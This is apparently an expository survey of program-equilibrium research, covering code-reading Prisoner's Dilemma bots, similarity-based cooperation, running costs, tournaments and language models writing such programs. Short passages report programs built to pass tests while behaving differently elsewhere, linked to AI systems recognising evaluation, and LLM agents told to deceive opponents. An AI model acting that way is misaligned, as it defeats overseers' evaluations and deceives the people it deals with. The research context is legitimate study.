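Between the two thresholds, no author in a cooperative population has a reason to change programs, but over a very long time chance copying will usually leave the population defecting.

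The winning strategy never forgives, because P is smaller than Q after "different", so cooperating then only lowers the expression above. A direct comparison gives the same result: if half the population forgives with probability g and the other half never does, the unforgiving half earns g(3d − a)/2 more on average. The unforgiving half loses a little to false alarms among its own members but gains more from the other half's forgiveness.

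Levine and Pesendorfer also give an example in which poor recognition makes players worse off than having no signals. Players can trade, do nothing, or lower their own payoff to harm the other player. At some levels of signal accuracy, players in the long run do nothing after a good signal and harm the other player after a bad one.

These results depend on strangers being unable to pass as copies. Levine and Pesendorfer find that cooperation disappears if someone introduces a strategy that no other strategy can distinguish from its own copies. The detection rate for a program that looks like a copy is no higher than the false-alarm rate. If that program always defects, it earns 3 − 2a, more than the 2 − a that a real copy earns.

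### Cooperating with similar programs

The models so far treat any two programs as either the same or different. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, instead let each program observe one number, a noisy measure of how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might infer it from evidence that they share a code base.

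In the main example, each program's author chooses a threshold θ, and the program cooperates if the difference it observes is no more than θ. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − Δ, where Δ is at most 1/2. The true difference rises to Δ, so player 2's program now defects with probability Δ. Player 1's program defects with probability 2Δ, because its threshold has fallen while the difference has risen. Player 1 gains 2Δ by defecting more often and loses Δ times the value of player 2's cooperation. If that value is 3, player 1 loses Δ overall and the equilibrium is strict.

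The running example is exactly on the border because the other player's cooperation is worth 2, so player 1's gain and loss cancel. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but not a strict one, and a small group with a slightly lower threshold could spread. That group earns 2 against the majority, the same as the majority earns against itself. When members of the group meet each other, they earn 2 − Δ, while the majority earns only 2 − 3Δ against them.

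Increasing the noise doesn't make cooperation harder here, because if the noise doubles, authors can double their thresholds and everything else stays the same. The shape of the noise matters more. With bell-shaped noise and the running payoffs, the equilibria are the pairs of equal thresholds no higher than the peak. These equilibria are strict, but each program cooperates at most half the time, so neither player earns more than 1.5. If most of the noise were near its upper limit, the programs could cooperate fully in a strict equilibrium.

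Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a different problem, in which players can sometimes fake the signal by making the observed difference zero. If faking works more than half the time, a player with the running example's payoffs can gain by always defecting against a program that would otherwise always cooperate. Block and Levine's condition gives the same limit when there are no false alarms.

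The main theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues is that programs can support as much cooperation when they see only a single number for how different they are as when they can read each other's source code. For any outcome that gives each player at least what the other can't prevent them from getting, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure can be as simple as 0 for the intended pair of programs and 1 if either player submits anything else, in which case the other player's program punishes the change. This shows what is possible, but someone must first design the measure to pick out the intended programs.

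A more natural measure allows fewer equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games like the running example, where each action has a separate effect on each player's payoff. They prove that both players earn the same in the best equilibrium if the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and reveals little about the other program when it is high. If one player earned less, that player could usually do better by copying the other's program. The result rules out lopsided equilibria like the one in which player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.5.

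Equal accuracy matters because otherwise the player with worse information can earn more. Suppose player 1's program always recognises a copy, but player 2's program sometimes mistakes a copy for a different program. Player 2's program then defects occasionally while player 1's program keeps cooperating, so player 2 earns more.

### Can programs learn to do this?

Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether machine learning can find these equilibria. Each action is a mathematical function, and the closer a network's function is to a particular target, the more the network cooperates. The payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks also observe a noisy measure of how different they are from each other.

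The researchers started with two random networks and trained them in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 runs, the pairs generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network has a reason to cooperate with similar opponents only if its opponent already does so, and random networks don't.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. All 28 pairs learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. When the researchers then trained the networks against each other, 26 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to defection.

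The networks became less cooperative in the second stage, and many ended up cooperating only slightly even when the difference was small. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the first stage can leave a network too willing to cooperate with dissimilar opponents. Learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not prepare it for a trained opponent that is similar but less cooperative.

### When programs have only a belief about each other

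In the partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a belief about which program it faces, instead of a single number. This belief depends on the program the opponent submitted, so a player who switches programs may change the belief that the opponent's program receives. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent's program exactly, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, the belief is the same for every opposing program, and the game reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

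Cooperation can also disappear when the beliefs carry some information. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if they can replace any program they might submit with one that takes whatever action they want but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have such deviations and their programs cooperate, player 1 can switch to a program that defects but produces the same belief. Player 2's program still cooperates, so player 1 gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria without randomisation can only produce the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection.

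Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a player who can test the opponent's program only on certain inputs. The opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently elsewhere. The tests deter the opponent from doing this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

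Their experiments use the library of eight programs and beliefs that usually give some information about the opponent. A program's caution, α, sets how sure it must be before it cooperates. Suppose DupocBot, their bounded version of FairBot, believes that its opponent is DupocBot with probability 60%, CooperateBot with probability 25% and DefectBot with probability 15%. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 85%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

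Duclaux and colleagues generate the beliefs from two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, two programs are easier to confuse the more often they act alike against members of the library. With syntactic signals, they are easier to confuse the fewer edits it takes to turn one program's code into the other's. Transparency is again the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

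For each level of caution, this table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 1, cooperation requires complete transparency because, with any less, the beliefs give some probability to every program in the library, including DefectBot. Among lenient programs, syntactic signals support cooperation at lower levels of transparency than behavioural signals do, but among more cautious programs, behavioural signals support it at lower levels.

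Duclaux and colleagues also simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At and above each threshold in the table, every simulated population reaches full cooperation, even though mutual defection remains an equilibrium. (The same paper studies these dynamics separately for full transparency.)

Below the thresholds, the populations almost always end in mutual defection. Three small exceptions occur with behavioural signals, at a transparency of 0.03 when caution is 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 when caution is 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 when caution is 0.9. In these cases, the populations cycle indefinitely among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about 20% of games.

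### What these thresholds say about leniency

Lenient programs can cooperate with less information, but too little information makes them exploitable. With no information, each of the eight programs has a 1/8 probability of being the opponent. In the main experiments, DupocBot would cooperate with three of them, which together have a probability of 3/8. If its caution were 0.2, it would cooperate with every opponent, including DefectBot.

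The experiments also don't show whether authors would choose to be lenient. Duclaux and colleagues set one level of caution for all the programs in each experiment, and players choose only among the eight programs, so an author can't submit a slightly more cautious version of DupocBot to take advantage of a lenient opponent. In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, which does let stricter strategies compete with more forgiving ones, the stricter ones win.

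The payoffs differ from the running example too. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so there is more to gain from cooperation. The results also assume that when a bounded program's search for a proof fails, there is no proof of this failure within the same length limit. Whether this is true is an open problem. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. For more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges at low transparency.

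The exact thresholds are specific to this library. Adding a program would change the initial uncertainty and the behavioural signals, which depend on how programs act against the whole library. Duclaux and colleagues tried other sets of programs only at full transparency.

Which program we added could matter a great deal. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. Changing the one instruction that tells it to cooperate produces a program that always defects but has almost the same code. None of the eight programs imitates DupocBot this closely. With syntactic signals, DupocBot would find this program much harder to distinguish from a real copy of itself than DefectBot, whose code is much shorter. A lenient DupocBot that cooperates safely within the original library could therefore be exploitable at the same level of transparency if this program were added.

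## Do running costs and evolution wear conditional cooperation away?

FairBot has to search for a proof before it acts, while CooperateBot contains a single instruction. If everyone else submits FairBot, the search achieves nothing, because every opponent would have cooperated anyway. Some players might drop the check to save computation, or because it makes no difference to them, and if enough of them do, defection becomes profitable.

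### Drift

Suppose authors in a large population meet in random pairs, and the more successful programs become more common. Everyone starts with FairBot, and checking is free. CooperateBot and FairBot each earn 2 against either program, so CooperateBot's share of the population, c, can rise or fall by chance. A DefectBot that enters this population earns 3 against each CooperateBot and 1 against each FairBot, averaging 1 + 2c. This is more than 2 once CooperateBots make up over half the population.

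If random changes are as likely to raise the number of CooperateBots as to lower it, a single CooperateBot among N programs has a 2/N chance of spreading to half the population before it dies out. With 100 programs that chance is 2%, so CooperateBot will eventually spread that far if authors keep trying it.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes the same process in repeated games, where it is called an indirect invasion. Players who always cooperate drift into a population that uses tit for tat, and players who always defect then exploit them. If the game lasts long enough on average, no strategy can resist every indirect invasion. García and van Veelen therefore expect populations to keep moving between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated the strategies are.

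Program games offer one way to prevent drift. Any other program earns at most 1 against CliqueBot, so no other program can drift into a population of CliqueBots. A strategy in a repeated game lacks this protection because it can respond only to the other player's moves, and a different strategy can make the same moves as a copy would.

Defection is also less secure in program games than in repeated games. Tit for tat loses the first round to a player who always defects, but FairBot loses nothing to DefectBot, since both earn 1 when they meet. FairBots earn 2 with each other, so even a few of them will spread among DefectBots. If the population contains only CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, FairBots do better than DefectBots whenever they outnumber CooperateBots. FairBots eventually outnumber CooperateBots because they earn more against DefectBots, and cooperation then recovers.

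A running cost removes this advantage. Suppose FairBot pays k in every game. CooperateBot now earns k more than FairBot in a cooperative population, so it spreads steadily instead of by chance. Among DefectBots, FairBots with a share f earn 1 + f − k, which is less than DefectBot's 1 unless f is above k. If k is 0.02, FairBots can't spread until they make up 2% of the population. With only these three programs and a small cost, almost every starting population ends in mutual defection. (The calculations for program games here and in the next subsection follow from the running payoffs and are not published results.)

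### When mistakes make checking worthwhile

Checking is useful only if some opponents would otherwise take advantage. Suppose a share δ of opponents submit DefectBot by mistake. FairBot earns P = 1 against each of them, and CooperateBot earns S = 0. Everyone else cooperates with both programs, so FairBot does better overall if

δ(P − S) > k.

With the payoffs in the running example, FairBot earns more than CooperateBot whenever the mistake rate exceeds the cost of checking. If 3% of opponents submit DefectBot by mistake and checking costs 0.02, FairBot earns 1.95 and CooperateBot earns 1.94. This gap of 0.01 doesn't depend on how many CooperateBots there are, so their share shrinks instead of drifting.

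Only mistakes that FairBot can detect in time have this effect. Invisible execution errors hurt FairBot and CooperateBot equally, and if every program has visible errors, FairBot loses all its partners.

The more often a program cooperates with defectors, the less it gains from detecting them. Epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its advantage over CooperateBot is only δ(1 − ε) − k. When ε is 1/2, mistakes must be twice as common for it to outperform CooperateBot as they must be for FairBot to do so.

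Selten's test lets mistakes become arbitrarily rare. If the cost stays fixed, δ eventually falls below k, and CooperateBot becomes the better reply to FairBot. Mutual FairBot therefore fails the test at any positive cost, even though it can survive in a population where people keep making mistakes.

Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found a similar benefit of mistakes in repeated play. Earlier work had shown that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in this game, because some other strategy can always do equally well and spread by drift. But if players always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves can occur, and strategies that differ only in how they respond to unusual sequences no longer tie. Boyd shows that a strategy can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence.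 A modified version of tit for tat meets this condition, so mistakes can protect established cooperation, but always defecting meets it too.

### Costly machines in repeated games

Economists have studied running costs mainly with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's moves determine which state comes next. A machine that always defects needs one state, while tit for tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for retaliating. In the most common version, complexity only breaks ties, so a machine with fewer states is better if the payoffs are equal.

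Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, conclude that evolution favours cooperation in this setting. Under a modified definition of evolutionary stability, only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can last. In the running example, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) argues that this result depends on Binmore and Samuelson's modified definition of evolutionary stability. They first compare how two machines do against the whole population, including a few newcomers, and count states only to break ties. Under the standard definition, a newcomer can invade immediately if it has fewer states than the established machine and does as well against that machine as the machine does against itself. Volij proves that only the machine that always defects is evolutionarily stable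 under the standard definition.

The proof resembles the argument about drift. Take any machine with at least two states that is a best reply to itself. Another machine of the same size can make the same moves against it while ignoring what the opponent does. The two machines earn the same against each other and against their own copies, so the second can spread by drift. But always defecting is a best reply to the second machine, and it needs only one state.

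FairBot fails under both definitions if we count its proof search as extra complexity. CooperateBot earns the same as FairBot against both FairBots and CooperateBots, so both definitions favor CooperateBot, the simpler program. CliqueBot passes both because no other program earns as much against CliqueBot as CliqueBot itself does. With a running cost of k, two CliqueBots earn 2 − k each, and any other program earns at most 1 against CliqueBot, so the equilibrium lasts as long as k is below 1. Volij's construction doesn't work against CliqueBot, which reads its opponent's text instead of watching its moves.

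A cost that only breaks ties is smaller than any difference in payoff, so even very rare mistakes outweigh it. Volij notes that in 1990 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin found cooperation to be the only stable outcome in a noisy version of the game, under a particular assumption about how players rank possible mistakes.

*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) shows that when costs are small but do reduce payoffs, always defecting has a uniform invasion barrier, so newcomers of any kind fail to spread if their share of the population is below some fixed level, like the 2% in the FairBot example. None of the more cooperative equilibria can resist indirect invasions. Even so, the average level of cooperation can vary widely as a population moves between equilibria.

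### A mixture that supports its own checking

The three-program population collapses because DefectBot is the only one of the three that exploits CooperateBots. PrudentBot, a fourth program, also exploits them, but it cooperates with FairBots. In a model posted on an online forum, adding PrudentBot can keep cooperation going even when reasoning lowers a program's payoff.

The model charges each program e for each level of reasoning it needs. CooperateBot and DefectBot need none. FairBot needs one, to prove what its opponent does. PrudentBot needs two, because it also has to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. If DefectBots, CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots have shares d, c, f and p, their average payoffs are:

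| Program | Levels of reasoning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 + 2c |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2c + 2f |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 − d − e |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 + c − d − 2e |

When checking didn't reduce payoffs, PrudentBot weakly dominated the other three programs. When it does, the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation with less checking. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. If each author must choose a single program, mutual DefectBot is therefore the only equilibrium.

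But authors can also randomise, or a population can contain several programs. Suppose nobody submits DefectBot, so d = 0. For the other three programs to coexist, they must earn the same:

- CooperateBot earns 2c + 2f, which equals 2 − 2p because the three shares add up to 1. FairBot earns 2 − e. These are equal if p = e/2.
- PrudentBot earns 2 + c − 2e. This equals FairBot's 2 − e if c = e.
- The remaining share, f = 1 − 3e/2, belongs to FairBot.

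All three programs then earn 2 − e. DefectBot would earn 1 + 2e, which is less if e is below 1/3, so no author gains by changing programs. If e is 0.02, the result is:

| Program | Share | Payoff before costs | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2% | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| FairBot | 97% | 2.00 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| PrudentBot | 1% | 2.02 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| DefectBot | 0% | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |

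CooperateBots avoid the payoff penalty for checking opponents but lose the same amount when PrudentBots exploit them. PrudentBots incur an extra penalty for a second level of reasoning, which their gains from exploiting CooperateBots offset. Each author gets the same payoff as in a population of only FairBots, although that population would not be in equilibrium.

The mixture remains an equilibrium if authors may submit any modal agent, meaning one that acts only on proofs about its opponent's behaviour. To do better, such a program would have to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot using only one level of reasoning. That is impossible because FairBot would behave just like CooperateBot if arithmetic were inconsistent and could prove anything, and a program needs a second level of reasoning to rule out that inconsistency.

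In another, much worse mixture, FairBot has a share of e, DefectBot has the rest, and everyone earns 1 on average. If e is 0.02, FairBot's share is the 2% that FairBots need before they can spread among DefectBots.

We can combine this model with the earlier condition for mistakes. From the payoffs above, FairBot earns more than CooperateBot whenever

d + 2p > e.

Both DefectBots and PrudentBots make it costly to cooperate unconditionally, and a PrudentBot counts twice because FairBot earns 2 against it and CooperateBot earns 0. Suppose that e is 0.02 and 1% of submissions are accidental DefectBots. PrudentBots then need a share of only 0.5%, instead of 1%, to keep CooperateBots in check. If more than 2% of submissions are accidental DefectBots, FairBot beats CooperateBot without any help. CooperateBots disappear, and PrudentBot no longer has anyone to exploit, so every author who avoids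 a mistake submits FairBot. (This extension follows from the payoffs and is not part of the original model.)

### Cycles instead of a settled mixture

A population does not necessarily settle at an equilibrium. The model's author simulated a population in which each program grows in proportion to its average payoff. Small disturbances near the cooperative mixture grew, and the population slowly spiralled away from it. The author did not prove this, but a calculation with the standard equations for such populations confirms it. If e is 0.02, each turn of the spiral is about 3% wider than the last.

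When running costs were small, the simulated populations then entered a large cycle from almost all starting points that included all four programs. FairBots made up nearly the whole population most of the time. Eventually CooperateBots became common enough for PrudentBots to spread by exploiting them. FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots because FairBots had lower running costs, and the cycle started again. DefectBots stayed very rare throughout.

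DefectBots stay rare because PrudentBots are usually better at exploiting CooperateBots. The payoff table implies that PrudentBot earns more than DefectBot whenever FairBots and PrudentBots together make up more than 2e of the population. When e is 0.02, DefectBots do better only if less than 4% of the population checks its opponents.

In a second simulation, newcomers arrived one at a time, and each permanently adopted whichever program did best against the existing population. No newcomer chose DefectBot unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots.

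The author presented this work as a first draft that someone else should check carefully. The simulations cover only four programs, and other models of growth might be more realistic. The author also believed, but had not proved, that mutual DefectBot is the only equilibrium without randomisation when every modal agent is allowed. The model's measure of cost is also debatable, because it assigns FairBot the same cost for checking CooperateBot as for checking another FairBot, although a proof about a one-line program should be much shorter.

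In a finite population, a program can also die out. The growth equations let a program's share become tiny without ever reaching zero, but in a population of 1,000, a program with a share of one in a million would have no copies left. If PrudentBots die out and nobody reintroduces them, only the other three programs remain, and costly checking leads to mutual defection.

### Eight programs with free checking

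Duclaux and colleagues studied a wider range of programs, but without running costs. Their experiments with full transparency use the same eight programs and payoffs as those with partial information. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

The equilibria of this game, including those in which authors randomise, form three separate groups:

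| Group | Programs in use | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18, or about 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot, the bounded version of FairBot, with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. The remaining probability can go to CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, but their share is limited because other programs can exploit these two.

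DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it becomes profitable if CooperateBot's share is above 2/3. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot, which it exploits, and 0 against DupocBot. When CooperateBot is at its limit of 2/3, OBot becomes profitable if TitForTatBot's share is above 2/9. Keeping both DefectBot and OBot unprofitable therefore requires a DupocBot share of at least 1/9. With the running payoffs, the same calculation limits CooperateBot to 1/2, the threshold for drift, and raises DupocBot's minimum share to 1/4.

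Duclaux and colleagues also ran their population simulation from 1,000 randomly chosen starting points. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 populations and was the sole survivor in only 8.

They repeated the simulations with other sets of programs:

| Programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
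|---|---|
| Seven: the original set without CupodBot | 100% |
| Eight: the original set | 100% |
| Ten: adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 97.5% |
| Twelve: also adding CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |

CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot each cooperate with every program except the one they are named after. DupocTrollBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it, while DupocBot earns 0. This advantage kept 23 of the 1,000 populations at full defection until the simulation ended. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. It treats the original eight programs exactly as DupocBot does, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. Adding CIMCIC restored full cooperation in every run.

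These results again assume that bounded programs can't find proofs about failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations with the original eight programs reached full cooperation, and the other 41 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

Those 41 populations may not be stuck permanently. Among DefectBots, DupocBot gains only when it meets another DupocBot, so its advantage is proportional to its share of the population. At a share of one in a million, it earns two millionths of a point more than DefectBot, which still lets it spread, but extremely slowly.

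Even a tiny running cost would reverse that advantage. It would also remove every fully cooperative equilibrium in the original set of eight programs. CooperateBot earns 2 against all three programs in the cooperative group, just as DupocBot does, so if DupocBot costs anything to run, authors do better by submitting CooperateBot. But without DupocBot, nothing stops DefectBot and OBot from exploiting the rest. (Duclaux and colleagues don't consider running costs, so this conclusion comes from their table of outcomes.)

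Under the main assumption, none of the eight programs both exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with DupocBot, so none can take PrudentBot's place in the costly mixture. Under the opposite assumption, EBot does both, but TitForTatBot exploits EBot. Accidental DefectBots could still make DupocBot worth running instead of CooperateBot, but their share would again have to be larger than the cost of checking, because the gap between P and S is 1 with these payoffs too.

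## Is trembling-hand perfection the right test of a robust program equilibrium?

Researchers in this field regard FairBot as robust and CliqueBot as fragile, but Selten's test doesn't distinguish between them. If players may submit any program, the equilibria in which both submit FairBot, both submit CliqueBot, or both submit DefectBot are all trembling-hand perfect.

The intuition behind robustness in this literature is that a reasonable, harmless change to a program shouldn't ruin cooperation. In the February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that this intuition hasn't been formalized because it is unclear which changes are harmless and how severely programs should punish the rest. The answers probably depend on the game.

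### What people mean by robustness

People who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, can't agree on a common text beforehand. One natural requirement is therefore that independently written programs cooperate, as FairBots do but CliqueBots don't.

Researchers also want programs to respond to what an opponent does, not to how its code is written. Filan compares this with a problem in decision theory. Any decision procedure can look bad if we imagine someone who punishes whoever uses it, so a fair test should depend only on what people choose. Program games have the same problem, because for every program there is another that defects against that program's exact text and cooperates with everything else.

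*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) defines this requirement for strategies written in ordinary prose. One player can share a sum equally or take all of it, and a language model decides which by reading both players' strategies. Two strategies are equivalent if they make the same choice toward each strategy in the pool and each strategy in the pool makes the same choice toward both of them. A strategy is "extensional" if it treats equivalent strategies alike. But no strategy in the pool can fail this test, because two strategies that it treated differently wouldn't be equivalent.

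The definition works better if strategies count as equivalent whenever they make the same decisions. In a tournament of nine strategies, three made the same decisions, sharing with every strategy except the one that always takes. A strategy called Cooperation coalition shared with one of these three and took from the other two, so it fails the repaired test. There may still be a good reason to treat the three differently, since they follow different rules and could behave differently towards strategies outside the tournament.

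FairBot doesn't respond only to behaviour either. CupodBot cooperates with the bounded FairBot, but FairBot defects because it can't find a proof that CupodBot will cooperate.

Tolerance of small differences is a requirement about payoffs. Filan suggests that a program that fails should at least not fail badly, whereas a single extra space costs two CliqueBots half their payoff. Strictness is a requirement about incentives. An equilibrium can meet either requirement without the other, as this table shows:

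| Requirement | Mutual CliqueBot | Mutual FairBot | Mutual DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfect, with every program allowed | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict | yes | no | no |
| Cooperates with independently written versions | no | yes | no |
| Responds to behaviour and not to wording | no | mostly | yes, by ignoring both |
| Keeps its payoff if one author adds a space | no | yes | yes |
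| Cooperates when every program has a visible 1% execution error | yes | no | no |

### Different programs that cooperate

Oesterheld's 2022 compatibility theorem is the best evidence that FairBot meets the first of these informal requirements, cooperation between independent authors. The theorem covers FairBot, CIMCIC, epsilon-grounded FairBot and the version of PrudentBot that tolerates a little randomness. Any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, even though some search for proofs and one runs its opponent.

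The proof for FairBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot has four steps:

1. If arithmetic proves that epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, epsilon-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if there is a proof that epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. Arithmetic can establish this from the two programs' code.
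4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves that epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and epsilon-grounded FairBot does the same.

CIMCIC doesn't even need Löb's theorem, because it only has to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, which is step 2.

PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot at a rate of at least θ, so it cooperates with epsilon-grounded FairBot only if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects. With the running example's payoffs, it then earns 1.2 on average, and epsilon-grounded FairBot earns 0.9.

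Each pair is an equilibrium because no program can earn more against any of the four than the payoff from mutual cooperation. With the running payoffs, this requires ε to be at most 1/2. The theorem therefore also implies that if an author means to submit one of the four programs and submits another of the four by mistake, neither player loses anything.

CliqueBot is the obvious exception. The theorem also assumes unlimited proof searches. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the bounded versions of FairBot and CIMCIC still cooperate, but whether the bounded PrudentBot does too depends on the open problem about proof length.

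Prediction errors can also destroy compatibility. Suppose ε is 0.01 and epsilon-grounded FairBot's code contains a visible 1% chance of misreading its simulation. FairBot can no longer prove that this program cooperates, so FairBot defects, and epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates only about 2% of the time. If the misreadings come from a hardware fault that doesn't appear in the code, FairBot still cooperates, and its opponent does so 99% of the time. A threshold FairBot that requires 99% cooperation would cooperate in both cases. (These calculations follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

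### What went wrong in tournaments

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran an online tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once and had ten seconds to choose a move. The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Glass takes this as a sign that the attempts to analyse code had failed badly.

Luck explains part of the result. Three entries always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, the original winner came third, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

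The program with the highest average score cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. The runner-up was meant to copy its opponent after checking that the opponent could reproduce its own code. Its author expected many cooperative partners, but in the original run the program defected against every opponent.

Other entries had more obvious faults. One author noticed that his program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway. Another author hurriedly cut down a program after it failed to run on a different system. Another program searched its opponent's code for certain words and cooperated if it found none, so it cooperated with DefectBot.

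Entrants could also cause errors in other people's programs. The program with the highest average waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The waiting program earns 1 either way, so the delay would be pointless in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and helps only in a contest where players care about their rank. This is one reason to be careful about treating tournament winners as good equilibrium strategies.

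The tournament also gives some evidence of which programs people submit. Whether FairBot or PrudentBot does better in the five-program game depends on whether CooperateBots or TitForTatBots are more common. TitForTatBot seems harder to write by accident, but it was the sample entry in the tournament's rules, so anyone who copied the sample would have submitted it.

Filan took part in a later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market website, which limited programs to 240 characters of JavaScript and disqualified any that took too long to run. Many entrants looked for a piece of text that would by itself mean "I will cooperate". Filan thinks such crude checks were better than nothing for authors who couldn't fit a cleverer analysis into so little space. Each person could submit three programs, and Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to have two of them help the third. A sequel,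 described on the page *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma*, raised the limit to 300 characters and supplied a function for simulating the opponent.

Experts also misjudge what programs will do. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They said that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against everyone. An author who submitted DIMCID as a conditional cooperator would then in effect have submitted DefectBot. DIMCID defects because the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is automatically true if DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect.

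### Language models as authors and readers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models predict what programs do. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. TitForTatBot has to make almost the same prediction about its opponents.

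The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code, so it must have relied mainly on what the code did. The models made significantly more mistakes about strategies that use randomness. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

If a simulating program misread 12% of its opponent's actions at random, the formula for g* would give a generosity of 0.34 and a cooperation rate of 84%. But a language model's mistakes may not be random, since a model that misunderstands a program once may misunderstand it every time.

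In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games and revised them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. This makes sense because a program that can observe its opponent's moves for ten rounds has less need to read the opponent's code than a program in a one-shot game, where the code is the only information available.

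Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the agents' payoffs to simulate a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the non-exploitative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

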